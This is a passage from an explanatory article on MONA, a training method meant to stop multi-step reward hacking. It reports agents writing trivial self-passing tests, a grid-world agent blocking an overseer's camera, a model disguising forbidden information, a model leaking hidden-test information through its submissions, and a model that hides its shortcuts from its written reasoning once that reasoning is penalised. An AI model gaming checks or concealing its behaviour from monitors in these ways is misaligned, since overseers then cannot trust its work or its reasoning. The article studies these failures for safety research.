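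Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 0.1 for being correct, and the code then passes all the easy tests but only 70% of the thorough ones. The totals are

- easy tests: 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1;
- thorough tests: 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8.

Ordinary training reinforces the easy tests. Under MONA, the first step earns 0.1 whether the tests are easy or thorough, because the score ignores coverage. Training therefore favors neither.

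After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating openly. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. On the same problem, the MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Later, the ordinary agent repeated one test ten times for any problem and wrote code that always returned the same value.

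The ordinary agent earned the higher training reward, but the MONA agent did better on thorough tests that neither agent had seen. Both received the same rewards for the same steps, and both tried the hack during training. This is strong evidence that the difference came from how training passed rewards back to earlier steps, although the setting was artificial. Each task had only two steps, and the researchers prompted the model to write incorrect solutions so that training had something to improve.

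### Blocking the camera

In a small grid world, the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. It receives 1 for each box that goes in and −0.01 for each step. A camera ends the task when it detects a box falling into the hole. An agent that looks further ahead can block the camera with one box, push the other in, and then push in the first.

If the honest solution takes 5 steps and the hack takes 15, their returns are 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and 2 − 0.15 = 1.85. Because a task lasts at most 50 steps, the penalty for the extra steps is always smaller than the reward for the second box. An agent that maximises its full return will therefore block the camera whenever it has time to push in both boxes.

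Farquhar and colleagues trained agents with value iteration and varied how many steps ahead they looked. For the approval, they used the value function of a policy that does the task honestly. An agent that looked one step ahead, as in MONA, pushed in one box and stopped. Agents with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera.

The researchers then added random errors to the approval. One-step agents failed more often, and looking a few steps further ahead helped agents complete the task. Even with large errors, some middle horizon produced good results without the hack. A designer would have trouble finding that horizon by comparing rewards, because the hack earns more than the intended solution.

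The safe horizon depended on how complicated the hack was. In a version where the agent needed several boxes to block the camera, it learned to cheat only at a longer horizon. Designers don't usually know how many steps the easiest hack takes. A longer horizon also doesn't always raise the return. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

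Besides steering new agents away from discovering the hack, MONA corrected an agent that already used it. The researchers started this agent with a policy that always blocked the camera, and with MONA it learned to do the task as intended.

### Why the overseer shouldn't wait for the outcome

The hack can return if the overseer sees how an action turned out before rating it. In the programming example, suppose the overseer rates tests by how much of the code eventually passes them. The easy tests then get an approval of 1.0 and the thorough ones 0.7. The later reward has become part of the reward for the first step, so the agent learns to write easy tests again.

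Using a separate, fixed model for the later steps doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can learn what influences that model. In an experiment on loan decisions, a model given ordinary training learned to pass on forbidden information in disguise. MONA prevented this, but the behavior returned when approval depended on a fixed model's decisions.

Farquhar and colleagues rank several sources of approval by safety. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. This is also the most restrictive, because the agent can't benefit from a plan that the overseer couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that the overseer will often do better to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task. In the least safe, the overseer plays out the whole task, adds up the rewards and uses the total as approval,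 which is the same as ordinary training.

Reward hacking is still possible when the overseer uses predictions to judge actions. If the overseer asks a prediction market how much reward an action will lead to, traders may notice that the action sets up a successful hack and forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the action without knowing why it would earn that reward. The prediction should therefore be about what the overseer wants, not the measured reward.

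Farquhar and colleagues discuss another 2025 proposal, by Liang and colleagues, which shows raters simulated outcomes so that a model gains less by telling users what they want to hear. Showing raters these outcomes may help with a single misleading answer, whereas MONA is meant for hacks that take several steps. A designer worried about both must accept less protection against one or find another way to help raters judge single steps.

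### What MONA costs in performance

MONA can perform very well if the approval is good enough. If approval equals the value of continuing with the best policy, the short-sighted agent finds the best policy. This is like potential-based shaping with V*, where the agent also needs to look only one step ahead. If approval equals the value of letting an expert take over after the current step, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it can choose any action better than the expert's.

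An agent trained in the ordinary way will still usually earn more measured reward, because it can learn plans that no overseer would have approved in advance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made this move difficult or impossible to learn.

In Go, the reward for winning is correct, so a surprising plan that earns it is good. With a flawed reward, a surprising plan may be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may not be able to tell which. Designers who use MONA give up both kinds of plan. That makes sense when an undetected hack would do serious harm, but not when they can easily check the result.

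MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each of its ten tests and returns the expected answer. Short-sighted training still rewards this hack because it takes only one step. Designers have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and an agent that works for hours may take a great many such steps.

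In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought developers could manage by monitoring them and correcting the reward. The case for using MONA looks stronger since METR found GPT-5.6 Sol hiding code in intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. This is a multi-step hack if the model uses the information in a later submission. An overseer who rated each submission before seeing the final score would have had no reason to reward the leak, but nobody has shown that such a model would be as useful with MONA as without it.

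### Penalising what a model writes down

Developers can also reward or penalise the reasoning that many language models write before they answer. This may not be an effective way to supervise the process, because a model can change what it writes without changing what it does.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too. During that run, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

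Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also says that features of the model's solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. If shortcuts increased at the same rate, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. A developer who only searched the reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have seen an improvement while the behaviour got worse.

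The run was small and not part of any released model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and there the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This supports the explanation that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them.

MONA probably wouldn't have prevented this, because a model can write its reasoning and take the shortcut within a single step. Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, which keeps the reasoning more useful to monitors. But at the start of the run, the model was already leaving about one in nine shortcuts out of its reasoning.
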